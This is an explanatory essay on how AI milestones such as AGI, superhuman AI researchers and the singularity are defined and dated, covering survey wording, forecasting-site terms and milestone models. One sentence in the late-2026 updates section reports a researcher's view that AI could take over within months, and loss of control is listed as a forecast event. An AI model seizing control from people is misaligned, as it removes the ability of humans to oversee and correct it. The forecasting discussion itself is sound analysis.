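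On the other condition, Riemer and Peter argue that "surpass" makes no sense because people and machines don't share a common scale of intelligence. Human intelligence belongs to a living body with its own needs, whereas an AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. But if there is no common scale, that would also count against simply answering "no" when asked whether AI has surpassed us. The argument doesn't apply to thresholds that name a particular ability.

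Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, thought Altman might be right. The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) describes the singularity as the moment when AI becomes better than people at generating results. Romano pointed to mathematical problems that AI can solve and people can't. Mathematics is only one field, though. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as largely speculation, according to IT之家.

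Agreeing on a definition doesn't always settle the argument. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes two South African experts who agreed on the test but not on whether AI had passed it.

Bostrom suggested that people may not notice when they cross into the singularity. In remarks quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compared it to falling into a black hole. Someone who falls in passes the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return, while everything around them seems the same as before. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon is from its mass, but there is no such formula for AI, so nobody can yet check the claim that we have already passed the horizon without noticing.

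## Turning a threshold into a forecast

Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of 2029 and the singularity to arrive around 2045. Both dates come from the same book and the same growth curves, so they are 16 years apart because they refer to different events, not because the evidence differs. Many disagreements about when the singularity will come also arise because forecasters are dating different events, and the only way to tell is to find out which event each forecaster meant.

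### The classic forecasts

| Who, and when | Event | Date | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Within the twentieth century | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI | 2010, or 2010 to 2020 by another account | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI | The first third of this century, so by about 2033 | Open |
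| Kurzweil, 2005 | A computer that passes the Turing test | By the end of 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | About 2045 | Open |

Good said only that his machine was "more probable than not", which is a weak commitment. Someone who gives ten events a 60 per cent chance each should expect about four of them not to happen. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, Moravec in 1999 moved his date from 2010 to 2040. This was a fair revision because he changed only the date and still predicted the same event.

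Vinge gave calendar years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. A forecaster who always says "within thirty years" can never be proved wrong. Vinge's forecast has four years left. If a machine clearly more intelligent than people first appears in 2032, Vinge will have been wrong and Bostrom right, even though they had nearly the same event in mind.

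Vinge's essay contains no test for whether his forecast has come true, so "open" in the table means that nobody has shown it to be right or wrong. Some people might say it has already come true, because Vinge counts people who work closely with computers, and in November 2026 such a pair, Alpöge and Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community checked and confirmed the proof.

### A survey that asked the same thing twice

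The clearest evidence that wording matters is a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts asked them when machines would reach human level, and described that level in two ways. In one version, unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, people could build machines that do the same for every occupation. The median dates, which AI Futures Project also cites, were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation.

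An occupation is made up of tasks, or is one large task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The researchers put it 69 years later, likely because "every task" made them think of a long list of things computers are getting better at, and "every occupation" made them think of a judge or a surgeon.

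The effect was much smaller at the early end, where the dates were only ten years apart. The researchers gave machines a 10 per cent chance of doing every task by 2027 and a 10 per cent chance of doing every occupation by 2037. Their answers also depended heavily on whether they had to give a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability.

A similar survey a year earlier had a median of 2060 for every task. Changing the wording of the question therefore moved the date by 69 years, compared with 13 years for a year of rapid progress that included the release of ChatGPT. The dates are of little use now because the researchers gave them before any of the models of 2024 to 2026 existed. But the gap between the wordings is still a good reason to distrust any survey result quoted without its question.

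### Questions with written terms

Forecasting websites try to avoid this problem by specifying in advance what must happen. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) asks about a single software system that meets several conditions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, gives some of the terms. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine and can send images and audio as well as text. Each condition must be one that at least some people can meet. Metaculus also requires the system to answer exam questions in many fields, solve programming problems and, given suitable robot parts, assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

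The model car requirement strongly affects the date. An AI that did all the world's office work would still not count until someone connected it to a robot with hands good enough to assemble the car. People who quote the Metaculus date as the date for "AGI" rarely mention this.

In February 2025 the median forecast was April 2030, with the middle half of the forecasts between October 2026 and April 2038. By 15 March 2026 the median had moved about two and a half years later, to September 2032, according to a copy of the page stored by Longterm Wiki, while models improved quickly over the same 13 months. Both medians predate the evidence that made many forecasters change their minds in November 2026.

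Manifold's market on the same question has shown an expected date of 2036. Part of the difference may be that an expected date is an average, while Metaculus reports a median. A few forecasts of 2100 make an average later but hardly affect a median.

Written terms can also fail to capture what people mean by AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the system that meets Metaculus's terms will be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. Traders put the chance that it won't be at 76 per cent. The market is tiny, so the number means little, but the worry is reasonable. The more exactly people write a threshold, the more likely a machine is to meet its literal terms and still disappoint them.

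### The AI Futures Project's milestones

AI Futures Project gets around some of this by forecasting a series of events instead of one. Its definitions mostly ask what a company would do or how an AI compares with named groups of people:

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can do all AI research, with judgement as good as the best human researcher's |
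| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | AI exceeds the project's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | AI exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

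The definitions of SIAR and ASI need a scale. If the median professional scores 100 in some field and the best person scores 130, an ASI has to score 190. That threshold is far less demanding than the one for Chalmers's AI++, which has to be as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse.

An early version of the project's forecast appeared in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a well-known scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Many readers took that year for their prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year because it is the date by which the event has a 50 per cent chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 15 per cent chance of happening in 2027, 12 per cent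 in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029, 8 per cent in 2030 and 5 per cent in 2031. The most likely year is 2027, but the combined chance reaches 50 per cent only at the end of 2031.

In December 2025, forecaster Eli Lifland's median estimate for the arrival of an Automated Coder was mid-2032. He gave a 10 per cent chance of it arriving by mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance of it taking until after 2085. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to mid-2030 and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. They made these changes mainly because METR's time horizons had been growing faster than they had assumed.

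A forecast can also change a lot without any new evidence. According to AI Futures Project, the December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the one behind *AI 2027*, mostly because the forecasters had improved their modelling. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the December model's date for an Automated Coder could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one setting, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last.

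Small, steady changes in the doubling time can greatly change the forecast. Suppose AI needs ten more doublings and the next one takes four months. The wait is 40 months if they all take four months, 26 if each is 10 per cent shorter than the one before, and 64 if each is 10 per cent longer. The first two or three doublings are not enough to show which of these is happening.

### The new dates of November 2026

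In early November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November.

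All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given SAR a 50 per cent chance before 2029. These forecasts supersede the April dates for an Automated Coder, because an AI that can do all AI research can also do the coding.

Lifland and colleagues dated SAR by several methods:

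| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending recent progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing effect of each gain in AI capability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
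| Extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

When the methods forecast the same event, their dates differ by about a year and a half, far less than the 69-year difference made by a change of wording in the survey. Most of the methods use data from one company over one short period, which makes their agreement less impressive, and it would mean little if the acceleration there turned out to be temporary.

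In one of the fuller replies, *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster AI research is evidence about SAR but not about the step from SAR to TED-AI. People who expect that step to take a long time are usually thinking of another obstacle, such as the difficulty of collecting data outside AI research. An AI that designs excellent training methods may still need records of how good managers or doctors make decisions, and those records may not exist. AI Futures Project itself calls its translation from research ability to general ability "very rough", so this is a weak point in its date for TED-AI.

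Tadepalli also doubts the speed-up. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. By his calculation, even a sevenfold gain would mean that the company would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its AI models, which is hard to believe. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their colleagues to keep the latest AI. He calculates that this corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. He adds that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which could account for about as much of the acceleration as AI does. These objections also count against an early SAR, but they don't rule it out.

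Other people brought their dates forward in the same weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Croxton (2026) also covered the story for the news site Defense One, reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

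These forecasts are for different events. Christiano forecasts a loss of control, which might happen before or after AI beats the best experts in every field. Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" for both SAR and TED-AI, and Tadepalli uses it for TED-AI, while the AI Futures Project reserves it for ASI, which is further off than either. Three forecasts of "superintelligence in 2027" may therefore refer to three different thresholds. Mowshowitz also lists other events that people mean by "timelines", including the first effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone.

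How seriously to take such people depends partly on their record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is a reason not to dismiss early dates as hype, but it is weaker support for a date for superintelligence, since forecasters who are right about next year's models can still be wrong about an event that has never happened.

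### Building a forecast

The first step is to define the threshold precisely enough that strangers would agree on whether a machine had met it. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* suggests that this means AI that could advance AI research without human help at least about as fast as people do now, and could do virtually all the scientific work in most fields that people can do remotely. That is much easier to judge than "powerful", though two honest judges might still disagree about "virtually all" and "most".

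A stricter version, invented here as an example, might predict that a single AI system will pass the following test by 31 December 2035. The system does a week's work in each of 50 office occupations, which the organisers choose at random from an official list published in 2020. For each occupation, three people who hire for it compare the system's work with that of experienced employees, without knowing which is which. The system passes if they rank its work at or above the median employee's in at least 48 of the 50 occupations.

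A good way to test the wording is to ask people who disagree about AI to apply it to imaginary cases, such as a system that needs a person to log in for it, or one that takes three months to do the week's work. If their verdicts differ, the wording needs another sentence. These disagreements are much easier to settle now than in 2035, when some of those people will have money or a reputation at stake.

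The forecaster then estimates when the first milestone will arrive and how long the next will take after that. In the simplest case there is one date and one gap. Kurzweil, for example, predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity 16 years later, in 2045. If runaway self-improvement instead followed human-level AI after one year, the singularity would come in 2030, and if it followed after five, in 2034. The gaps of one and five years are invented, but people who agree completely about human-level AI could hold any of the three views.

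Real forecasts need probabilities for both steps, and the formula for combining them is

P(second event by year T) = Σ P(first event in year a) × P(gap is at most T − a, given a)

where the sum covers every possible year a. Suppose human-level AI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving in 2029, 40 per cent in 2033 and 30 per cent in 2040. Suppose also that the gap has a 40 per cent chance of being one year, 20 per cent of being five and 40 per cent of being 16, whenever human-level AI arrives. All of these percentages are invented. The chance of the singularity by 2038 is then

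0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42

The median date for human-level AI is 2033 and the median gap is five years, but the chance doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2041. Adding the two medians gives 2038, which is too early because medians don't generally add.

The gap may also depend on the first date. If human-level AI comes early because researchers have found much better algorithms, the next step will probably be quick too. Keeping the same percentages but pairing short gaps with early dates as far as possible raises the chance by 2038 from 42 to 60 per cent. The AI Futures Project accounts for this by simulating the whole course of events many times with different settings, so that a fast start can carry over to later milestones.

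Finally, the second event might never follow. A 20 per cent chance of that would shrink every probability in the first calculation by a fifth and move the median from 2041 to 2045. Even experts who have thought hard about the gap are very unsure how long it will be. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that ASI would come within a year of an Automated Coder and a 60 per cent chance that it would come within three, so even knowing the exact date of the first milestone would have left him with a wide range for ASI.

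Forecasters also have to state what they assume about people's choices. When Lifland and colleagues gave their dates in November, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down by much. Amodei has since proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months. The delay is probably longer for the later milestone because more generations of models would have to wait. Because the same policy shifts each date by a different amount, a forecast for one event can't simply be adjusted to fit another.

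### Common errors and their signs

The easiest mistake is to compare dates for different events. In February 2026, METR forecast 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032, and Lifland forecast an Automated Coder in early 2032. METR's forecast was more aggressive despite the similar dates, because coding is only part of AI research. The usual sign of this mistake is a list of names and years with no column for the event. A similar mistake is to mix medians, averages and most likely years in one list, or forecasts made before and after important news.

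Another error is to redefine the predicted event after its date has passed. If no computer has passed Kurzweil's Turing test by 2030, someone may say that he only meant a computer that could fool most people for five minutes, which GPT-4.5 has already done. Readers can check whether the quoted definition was in print before the deadline. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is valuable because it fixed the terms in 2002. Critics can make the same mistake in reverse by deciding, after a machine has passed a test, that the test never mattered. Even if they are right about the test, the forecaster still gets credit for the date.

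People also treat a precondition as if it were the event. Dating the singularity by hardware parity is the oldest example, and Tadepalli criticizes a recent one involving SAR and TED-AI. A reader can spot this mistake by assuming that everything the forecaster measured happens on schedule, then asking what could still prevent the event. For a chart of chip prices, the obstacle is missing software, and for a chart of the pace of AI research, it may be missing data from every other kind of work. If the forecast doesn't estimate how long it will take to overcome that obstacle, its date is for the precondition.
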